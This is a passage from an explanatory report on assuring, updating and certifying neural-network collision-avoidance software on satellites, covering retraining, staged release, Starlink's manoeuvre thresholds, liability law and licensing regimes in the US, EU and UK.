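On InnoCube, operators tightened the safety limits after launch. The network that flew on 30 October 2025 had not been trained under the new limits, so its developers retrained it on the ground. They penalised turns faster than 10 degrees per second, half the rate at which the guard would shut the network off. The new version flew that December. Operators can store several networks on board and switch between them by command.

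The guard's verification still applied to the new network, but operators can also change the guard's limits by command. After the first flight, they raised the maximum wheel speed on two axes from 1,000 to 1,500 revolutions a minute. A looser limit should be reviewed at least as carefully as a new network, because it weakens the protection against every network the satellite might run.

*Learning in Orbit* shows how much can go wrong outside the model. On 8 August 2025, the satellite spent about 13 minutes training an image model on 40 labelled thermal images of the Moon. The model's outlines overlapped the correct ones with a score above 0.9 out of 1. The team then used the model to keep the satellite pointed at the Moon. The first attempt crashed, and the next six went as follows.

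| Date | Average pointing error in first 3 minutes | Main change since the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 168 pixels | |
| 6 January 2026 | 200 pixels | Newly trained model |
| 9 January | 580 pixels | Fewer stored camera frames, to reduce delay |
| 10 January | 177 pixels | Faster camera, halved control gain, added smoothing |
| 26 January | 7 pixels | Gain halved again, smoothing removed |
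| 30 January | 14 pixels | None listed |

A retrained model's test score is not enough to re-approve the system that uses it, because faults can also come from the settings around the model. One satellite tried to turn twice as far as it needed to because its gain had accidentally been set wrong, and changing ordinary settings around the model fixed the problem. The training process also needs approval. On a ground copy of the flight computer, training caused a power failure after about 30 seconds. An earlier stress test had used more power on average but lacked the brief surges that caused the failure.

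### Releasing an update

In shadow running, a new version receives live data and records its decisions while the old version stays in control. Starlink's fleet makes enough manoeuvres to collect 3,000 such cases in three days. If the cases were independent and showed no errors, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate. The example satellite, which manoeuvres 46 times a year, would need 65 years to collect as many, so its operator would have to rely mostly on simulations and old conjunction messages. Shadow running also cannot show what happens after the new version acts, because the burns it chooses are never carried out.

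The operator next releases the update to a few satellites before the rest of the fleet. Suppose an update spoils 1 in 1,000 avoidance burns. Released to all of Starlink at once, it would cause about one bad burn a day. Released to 1% of the fleet, it would cause about one every three months. Staged release limits the harm, but rare faults take longer to appear. It works best against obvious faults, such as software that crashes on every satellite. Without it, a mistake in the update would reach all 10,000 satellites at once, and one storm could trigger it on all of them the same day.

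Rollback means returning to an earlier version. The flight computer in *Learning in Orbit* keeps a read-only "golden image" of its basic software and reverts to it if an updated copy fails. This protects against software that will not run, but not against a network that runs and makes bad decisions. In that case, an indicator has to trigger the rollback or a person has to order it. The earlier version may also no longer suit the conditions that prompted the update.

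### Starlink's changing threshold

Outsiders have learned of changes to Starlink's manoeuvre threshold, for example, through SpaceX's filings and the press. The table's figures for 2022 and 2026 come from the filings. The rest come from press reports, including Space Intel Report for 2021, *Starlink close encounters decrease despite ever-growing number of satellites* for late 2023 and Altagrove for late 2025.

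| Half-year to | Satellites move when the risk exceeds | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,219 |
| May 2022 | 1 in 100,000 | 6,873 |
| November 2022 | 1 in 100,000 | 13,612 |
| May 2023 | 1 in 100,000 | 25,299 |
| November 2023 | 1 in 100,000 | 24,410 |
| May 2024 | 1 in a million | nearly 50,000 |
| November 2024 | 1 in a million | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | lowered again | 144,404 |
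| November 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 3 in 10 million | 207,152 |

*SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months* reports Hugh Lewis's estimate that the satellites would have made about 25,000 manoeuvres in the half-year to May 2024 under the old threshold. The new rule therefore explains most of that doubling. A year later, the count nearly tripled after the threshold was tightened further by a factor of about three. If every tenfold tightening doubles the count, that change should have added only about 40%. Either many conjunctions fall between the two thresholds, or something else changed too, such as the size of the fleet or SpaceX's unspecified rules on miss distance. The latest rise, of 39%, came with no change in the reported threshold.

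De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* warned that the lower threshold made it hard to draw conclusions about the orbital environment. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gave the same figures without mentioning the threshold, so a reader could easily have concluded that orbit had become three times as dangerous.

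With a stricter threshold, each satellite accepts less risk but manoeuvres more often. A study by the Commercial Space Operations Center (COMSPOC) found that every avoidance manoeuvre disrupts forecasts of a satellite's path for several days, with errors of up to 40 km. Tripling the manoeuvres therefore affects every operator nearby. SpaceX should then review the part of its safety argument that concerns neighbours, and the neighbours should review the matching assumptions in their own safety cases. A neighbour that relied on the half-yearly filings might learn of the change seven months late.

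For the example satellite, the main triggers would be these.

| Trigger | What to review | Who would know first |
|---|---|---|
| The operator retrains the network | All evidence about the network's decisions | The operator |
| The operator loosens the guard's limits | Every claim that relies on the guard | The operator |
| A sensor or thruster degrades | Tests on flight hardware | The operator, if it monitors the part |
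| A satellite breaks up nearby | The simulator's debris | Tracking services |
| A neighbour changes its threshold or software | Assumptions about neighbours | The neighbour |
| The satellite misses a burn it needed | The hazard analysis and requirements | Possibly nobody, if the objects miss each other |

Adjusting the example satellite's own threshold would be a bigger change than it was for Starlink, because the developers can't make its network more cautious by editing a number. They would have to change the reward and retrain, which produces a new network.

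### Living cases and agreed changes

An operator can link claims in an assurance case to data from the satellite, which is called a dynamic assurance case. For example, the claim that the simulator is realistic might depend on the number of unannounced burns nearby each week. If the count leaves the range the simulator covers, the claim loses its support until someone reviews it. This works only for claims that can be tested in operation, so a year without a collision should do little to strengthen the case.

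Medical regulators can approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the manufacturer of a device with a learned component submit a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan may need one.

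Suppose the example satellite's operator retrains the network because thousands of Starlink satellites have moved through its altitude. Its plan allows training on new simulated traffic if the inputs, outputs, reward and guard stay the same. It requires four steps:

1. An independent team tests the new network on encounters that no earlier version has faced. Reusing old tests would invite the overfitting seen in ESA's prediction competition.
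2. The team compares the two versions case by case. If the old one fails 20 of 10,000 encounters and the new one fails 12, the new one looks better, but five of those 12 may be encounters the old one handled correctly. The plan must state whether that is acceptable.
3. Engineers repeat the tests on a copy of the flight computer, with the guard on and off.
4. The new version runs in shadow for a month before taking control, and the old one stays on board.

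The retraining fits the plan, but the move also showed that the simulator's model of the neighbouring satellites was out of date, a problem the plan does not cover. Unless the operator first corrects the simulator with tracking data on the lowered satellites, the new network could pass all four steps and still be wrong about how they behave. The dynamic case would help, because its claim about the simulator would already have lost its supporting evidence. The guard's verification and most of the hazard analysis would still count after the retraining, but the old network's flight record would not.

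### Urgent fixes

The main objection to this review is that it delays urgent repairs. If engineers find that the network ignores a certain kind of warning, a month of shadow running leaves a known fault in orbit.

Uploading an update can take longer than reviewing it, however. *AI in Space for Scientific Missions* gives an upload time of minutes to hours for new parameters. At an illustrative rate of 9,600 bits per second, the 6.5 MB model from *Learning in Orbit* would take 90 minutes to transmit, or about eight passes over a ground station, roughly a day's contacts. *Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data* (2026) proposes more compact updates. These save transmission time but not testing time, because changing a few parameters can alter any of the network's decisions.

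The operator can stop the danger before repairing the fault by switching to the conventional program or rolling back to the old network. Neither step needs a new review if the operator has approved and rehearsed both beforehand. Hasty repairs are also risky, as the poorly tested last-minute change to DART's navigation software showed.

If the fault is in the conventional program itself, the satellite has nothing safer to switch to. The plan needs an emergency route for this case: the smallest possible correction, a short set of tests chosen in advance, and a full review by a fixed date. The correction lapses after that date unless the reviewers accept it.

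## Independent certification and licensing

An operator that reviews its own updates does not have to convince anyone outside the company. However, Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private space activities by the appropriate state. The treaty lets each state decide how closely to examine those activities, so one might read a form and another might test the software.

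Approval can take at least five forms, which people often confuse.

| Form of approval | Who judges the example satellite's network | What approval means |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Its operator | The operator states that the network meets the requirements |
| Customer qualification | Whoever is buying the satellite | The customer accepts it as fit for the mission |
| Independent assessment | Experts who neither built nor operate it | The experts report what they found, including any doubts |
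| Independent certification | A separate body that issues certificates | The network meets stated requirements |
| Licence | A government | The operator may legally fly the satellite |

A government can license a satellite based on the operator's own declaration, and an independent assessor can find a serious fault but lack the power to stop the launch. The important features of any regime are who checks the AI system, what requirements they check it against, how much of it they can examine, and whether they can refuse approval.

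### Fault after a collision

States have a financial reason to look closely at what they license. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a "launching state" pays for damage that its space objects cause to other countries. A launching state is any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. For damage on the ground, the state pays whether or not anyone was careless. For damage in orbit, it pays only if the damage was due to its own fault or "the fault of persons for whom it is responsible" (Article III, quoted in Marakani, 2023).

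The Convention does not define fault. If the example satellite waits too long and hits another country's working satellite, the claimant has to find a person or organisation that was careless, because a neural network is not a person. It might be the developers, who left storms out of the simulator, or the operator, which flew the network without a guard. It might also be the state, if it licensed the satellite without asking how it made decisions.

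A company can be careless in releasing a machine whose behaviour it cannot predict, whatever the machine then does, so Taylor Wessing's *AI in orbit* goes too far in describing a "near-total erosion" of fault as a basis for liability in space. But such carelessness is hard to prove. As Völkerrechtsblog notes, a claim under Article III depends on showing causation and liability, and the operator holds the network, the simulator and the flight logs that a claimant would need.

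The claimant also needs a standard of care. No finished standard exists for learned components in space, so an operator could reply that it took as much care as anyone else. If two satellites collide while trying to avoid each other, each operator can also argue that its own burn would have been safe if the other satellite had held course. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, treats the 2021 encounter between Starlink and OneWeb satellites as a sign of this gap in the law.

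Li's *Autonomizing Outer Space* finds another gap in the ambiguous concept of the launching state. If a company sells an orbiting satellite to a foreign buyer, the original launching states remain liable, even though the buyer may retrain the satellite's neural network without consulting them.

The fault rule has had little practical effect. The only formal claim under the Convention came from Canada, after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris there in 1978. Canada did not need to prove fault because the damage was on the ground. Neither Russia nor the United States brought a claim after the Iridium collision in 2009. An operator therefore has little reason to fear a lawsuit over a collision in orbit, and safety depends more on checks before launch.

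Certification could make the fault rule easier to apply, since a claimant could show that an operator had flown without a certificate or violated the certificate's conditions. It could also protect a careless operator, who could cite the certificate as proof of care.

### Licensing in the United States

The FCC licenses satellites' use of radio and uses those licences to regulate collision risk and debris. In July 2026 it voted to replace its satellite rules with a new set called Part 100. The order, *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), describes a licensing "assembly line". The FCC will presume that an application serves the public interest if it complies with the rules, and applicants will certify much of their compliance themselves. The rules will take effect once the White House budget office has reviewed the information they require from applicants.

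One certification for satellites below geostationary orbit requires that each satellite's chance of hitting an object 10 cm or larger during its lifetime be at most 1 in 1,000. Because the limit applies to each satellite separately, a fleet of 1,000 satellites at the limit could expect one collision.

Suppose the example satellite would have a 1 in 100 chance of such a collision if it never dodged. To meet the limit of 1 in 1,000, its network must fail on no more than one in ten true collision courses. But the rule lets the applicant assume zero risk for any period in which the satellite "will be maneuvered effectively", and it sets no test for "effectively". If the network failed on one in five, the risk would be 1 in 500, twice the limit, yet an applicant that believed its network was effective would still enter zero.

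Some evidence would take little effort to obtain. By the 3/n rule, 30 simulated collision courses without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in ten, provided the simulator is realistic. The FCC could ask for such a test without any expertise in neural networks.

Applicants must also file a debris plan that supports their certifications and describes the reliability of the satellite's manoeuvring system. The FCC will not review the plan before granting the licence. It will rely on public comments to expose errors and on penalties to deter false statements, including inadvertent ones. Verizon warned that this could let errors through, and Viasat argued that certifications should not replace detailed evidence where the analysis is complex. The FCC decided that the benefit of faster licensing outweighed these concerns.

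Penalties work best when an applicant knows the truth and might be tempted to hide it. The operator of the example satellite may not know that its network ignores poor tracking data, and the public can't learn this from a debris plan.

Part 100 does more for neighbouring operators. Its main duties for satellites in low orbit are:

- **Predicted positions.** Operators must send accurate ephemerides, with covariances for planned manoeuvres, to the Space Force and at least one approved US tracking system. The FCC encourages updates every eight hours but does not yet require them.
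- **A human contact.** Someone with authority to make operational decisions about collision avoidance must be available at all hours.
- **Safety reports.** Twice a year, operators must report how many conjunctions they identified and how many led to action.

The reporting requirement gives other operators a duty that SpaceX had complained fell mainly on itself. NASA also wanted the reports to cover high-risk events and ephemeris quality. The FCC declined for now because of the burden on operators, but asked for further comments. The required figures would not show how often a guard overrode a neural network or when the operator last retrained it.

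When a conjunction warning arrives, the operator must review it and take "all possible steps" to assess and reduce the risk. The more sensible reading is that waiting for better tracking can be part of assessing the risk, but a literal reading could make waiting a breach if a burn was possible. Under either reading, it is unclear whether a neural network's decision counts as a review by the operator.

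Part 100's orbital certifications, safety rules and reporting duties do not mention autonomous or machine-learned software. They apply to satellites that use such software but impose no extra requirements on the operators.

FCC licensees can modify their operations, including their software, without telling the agency unless the change is on a list. The list includes any change that raises debris risk beyond what the licence permits, so the operator has to decide whether retraining its neural network does that. An operator that significantly changes its debris plan has 30 days afterwards to notify the FCC.

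The usual licence will last 20 years, up from 15 for most satellites and six for small ones. During that time, constellation operators can launch replacements that are not technically identical to the originals. This makes continuing supervision weak, because a company could obtain a licence for satellites that follow a written threshold and later replace them with ones that use a neural network under the same licence, provided it judged that the debris risk had not increased.

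On 20 August 2026, the US Department of Commerce's Office of Space Commerce announced a pilot of another form of approval, the Space Commerce Certification, for missions that do not fit existing rules. According to the National Law Review (2026), selected companies describe their missions, and the office consults agencies including the FCC, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The reviewers raise concerns, work out remedies with the company, and issue a certificate that may recommend good practice.

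The pilot is voluntary and non-binding, and participants still need all their usual licences. In its July order, the FCC said it would incorporate such certificates into licences where it could, but it keeps full discretion. The process is more like consultation than certification, because the agencies look for concerns instead of testing a system against fixed requirements. An ordinary communications satellite with a learned avoidance system might not be eligible, since its mission is not new.

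### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union is still negotiating the Space Act that the European Commission proposed in June 2025. The Act would make collision avoidance a legal duty, including a requirement to subscribe to a collision-warning service. National authorities would authorise operators with help from specialist technical bodies. Later standards and implementing rules would provide much of the technical detail and could cover learned components.

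On 19 November 2026, the European Parliament's industry committee approved its version of the Act by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions. The Brussels Times reported that the committee also backed opening negotiations with the member states. The Act is therefore not yet law, and its contents may change.

One of the committee's amendments could weaken technical assessment. According to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026), some applications would count as approved if the authority missed its deadline, subject to exceptions. This would protect companies from slow officials, but applications involving neural networks are likely to take longer to assess than most, so the systems that most need checking could be the most likely to be approved automatically. Lawmakers could avoid this by excluding software that controls avoidance manoeuvres from automatic approval.

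The EU's AI Act probably does not cover the example satellite. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on machinery or medical devices, but the list does not include a law on spacecraft. A system can also be high-risk because it has one of several listed uses, such as being a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

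Critical digital infrastructure includes public communications networks, so a satellite internet constellation might qualify. A neural network that protects its satellites from collision could then count as a safety component. The same neural network on an imaging satellite probably would not, although a collision would produce just as much debris. For this category, the Act lets the provider assess its own system, so even a broad reading of it would not require independent certification. Military systems are exempt.

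The United Kingdom has more of the tools needed for independent assessment. Its Civil Aviation Authority regulates aircraft and licenses satellite operators. Under the Outer Space Act 1986, which still applies to British companies operating from abroad, a licence can allow officials to inspect the operator's facilities and test its equipment. Suitable licence conditions could extend this to running test encounters on a copy of the example satellite's flight computer.

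British regulations also require companies that launch from the UK to submit a safety case. For satellites in orbit, the authority instead relies on its own technical assessment of the mission. Since it already reads safety cases for rockets, it could ask satellite operators for them too, but it would need staff who can judge a simulator and a reward function.

| Regime | Who checks | Against what | Access to the network | Power to refuse |
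|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC Part 100 | The applicant, with FCC enforcement later | Limits on collision risk, debris and disposal | No routine access | Yes |
| Space Commerce Certification | Several US agencies | Concerns they identify | Whatever the company provides | Only over the certificate |
| Proposed EU Space Act | National authorities and technical bodies | Safety, resilience and sustainability rules | Not settled | Yes, unless a missed deadline means approval |
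| EU AI Act, if it applies | The provider | Rules for high-risk AI | Full, because the provider built it | Authorities can act later |
| UK licensing | Civil Aviation Authority | Safety and debris requirements | Possible through licence conditions | Yes |

### The argument for mandatory certification

Suppose a government required an independent body to certify any learned component before it could decide on avoidance manoeuvres. The argument for this has six premises:

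1. The component's mistakes can harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. The operator's own interests do not protect those people well enough.
3. They cannot protect themselves by watching how the satellite behaves.
4. Independent assessors would find dangerous faults that the operator misses.
5. The assessors have suitable requirements to certify against.
6. The gain in safety is worth the cost and delay.

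Debris from one operator's satellite can endanger everyone else's, but some operators have more to lose from it themselves. SpaceX, which chose an unusually strict manoeuvre threshold, has so many satellites in neighbouring orbits that it would suffer badly from its own debris. A company with one cheap satellite near the end of its life has much less to lose.

Both premises apply equally to conventional software, so they do not explain why only learned components should need a certificate. The third premise partly does, since neighbours can predict the behaviour of a satellite that follows a published threshold, but not of one that a neural network controls. Even so, a fair rule would cover every system that decides on avoidance manoeuvres and require more evidence where the decision rule is harder to inspect. Otherwise, an operator could avoid certification by flying badly written conventional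 software.

The outside team's test of the wildfire detector supports the fourth premise, but it is only one case, and independent assessors can also miss faults. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing also made the software more powerful after its first safety assessment, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. An assessor of the example satellite's network would depend even more on what the developers disclosed, because the 737 MAX software had no learned component.

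### What an assessor could certify now

The fifth premise is currently false for a network that controls a satellite without a guard, because the standards for learned components are unfinished. An assessor could examine the network and report doubts about it, but would have no agreed basis for issuing a certificate. Mandatory certification would therefore ban such networks until a standard existed.

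A temporary ban may be acceptable in crowded orbits, where conventional software can already do the job, but it would be harder to justify elsewhere. Bratu, Makapela and colleagues point out in *Space Liability* that some future deep-space missions will be possible only without human control. Those missions seldom endanger other operators' spacecraft, so a rule limited to crowded Earth orbits would not affect most of them.

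A regulator could already certify a narrower claim about the example satellite if a conventional guard made an avoidance burn the default and the network could only postpone or reduce it. Existing standards cover such a guard. The certificate could state that the satellite will burn by the deadline if the probability of collision is still above the threshold, whatever the network decides. The operator would still be responsible for assessing whether the network saves fuel.

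The assessor would also have to examine what the guard depends on, since a false ephemeris could cause errors in both the guard and the network. The certificate should therefore list the tracking sources, the kinds of neighbouring object the satellite can handle, and the conditions, such as a severe storm, in which the guarantee no longer holds.

Certifying guarded systems first would also help produce the missing standard. *Navigating AI-lien terrain* (2024) proposes developing regulation of AI in space from the bottom up. Each assessment would show which evidence was useful and which requirements nobody could test. A standards committee could then build on those cases.

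### Assessors, foreign licences and delay

An assessor needs to understand orbital mechanics, reinforcement learning and safety engineering. Few people know all three, and operators can usually pay them more than a regulator can. If the regulator borrows staff from the companies it oversees, it risks repeating the FAA's mistake of relying too heavily on Boeing employees to certify the 737 MAX.

The shortage matters less at first because no operator has publicly described a learned component that makes avoidance decisions without human approval. A small team could handle the early cases, especially if several countries shared it and applicants paid for its time. The shortage would matter more if many companies adopted such components at once.

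A company that dislikes one country's rules can seek a licence in another, much as shipowners register vessels under flags of convenience. Governments also compete to attract the industry. In a statement the FCC (2026) published with Part 100, a commissioner called for "speed and simplicity" so that companies could operate hundreds of thousands of satellites. The European Parliament's committee also gave greater weight to competitiveness.

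Large markets give governments some power over foreign operators. Part 100 requires operators of foreign-licensed satellites who want access to the US market to submit the same orbital information and debris plan as American operators. The EU plans to admit operators from countries whose rules it considers equivalent, and the committee wants to limit these equivalence decisions to four years, with one possible extension of a year. The US or the EU could make certification a condition of access. That condition would not apply to foreign military satellites or to companies that serve only customers elsewhere, though their debris would be just as dangerous.

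**Slower improvements.** Certification can delay a safer version of the software along with a more dangerous one. Suppose an operator releases one new network a year. Nine in ten halve the satellite's risk, and one in ten multiplies it by k. If the operator releases every version immediately, the average risk over the following year, as a multiple of the old risk, is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1k = 0.45 + 0.1k.

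Now suppose that certification takes six months and stops every bad version. The satellite runs the old network for half the year, and the average becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.775.

Certification reduces the risk only if a bad update multiplies the danger by more than 3.25. If certification takes one month, that threshold falls to about 1.4. The numbers are invented, but they show that a slow certifier can make satellites less safe even if it never makes a mistake.

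The certifier could avoid much of this delay by approving routine updates in advance, along with an emergency switch to the guard.

### Insurers and agency customers

Insurers and customers might provide some of the same checks without a new law. An insurer can ask to see test results, the simulator or the network before agreeing to cover a satellite, and can refuse. Taylor Wessing's *From orbit to courtroom* notes that the United States and the United Kingdom require space operators to hold insurance that indemnifies the government. But in the United States this requirement comes with launch and re-entry licences, so it gives insurers little influence over a satellite's decisions years later.

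Part 100 requires operators of some constellations to post a bond, initially $10 million, to deter them from reserving radio frequencies for satellites they never build. The bond does not compensate victims of a collision.

An insurer's interests also differ from those of neighbouring operators. A policy on a satellite covers the loss of that satellite but not the debris. A liability policy pays others only up to a limit, and usually only if they can establish a claim. Fault in orbit is so hard to prove that the insurer may expect to pay very little even if the network is dangerous. The insurer also has almost no collision records for setting prices. Some operators of large constellations do not insure their satellites in orbit because they can afford to replace them.

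When a space agency such as NASA or ESA buys a satellite, it can use the contract to require access to the network, simulator and reward function, employ an independent team to test them, and refuse to accept the satellite. This could be a stricter check than any current licensing regime provides, but it protects nearby satellites only when an agency is the buyer. For other satellites, an agency can only advise. The FCC adopted NASA's suggestion of a minimum size for satellites in higher orbits, but not its suggestion that satellites in large constellations should remain able to avoid collisions while descending at the end of their lives.

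The FCC's July order provides for a framework in which it could take account of another federal agency's findings instead of repeating the review. If NASA had assessed a guarded collision-avoidance system for one of its own missions, the FCC might be able to use that assessment when a commercial operator applied to fly the same system. The FCC would still have to check that the orbit, software version and tracking sources matched those NASA had examined. The agencies are still developing the framework, and the FCC has promised to seek public comment on it.
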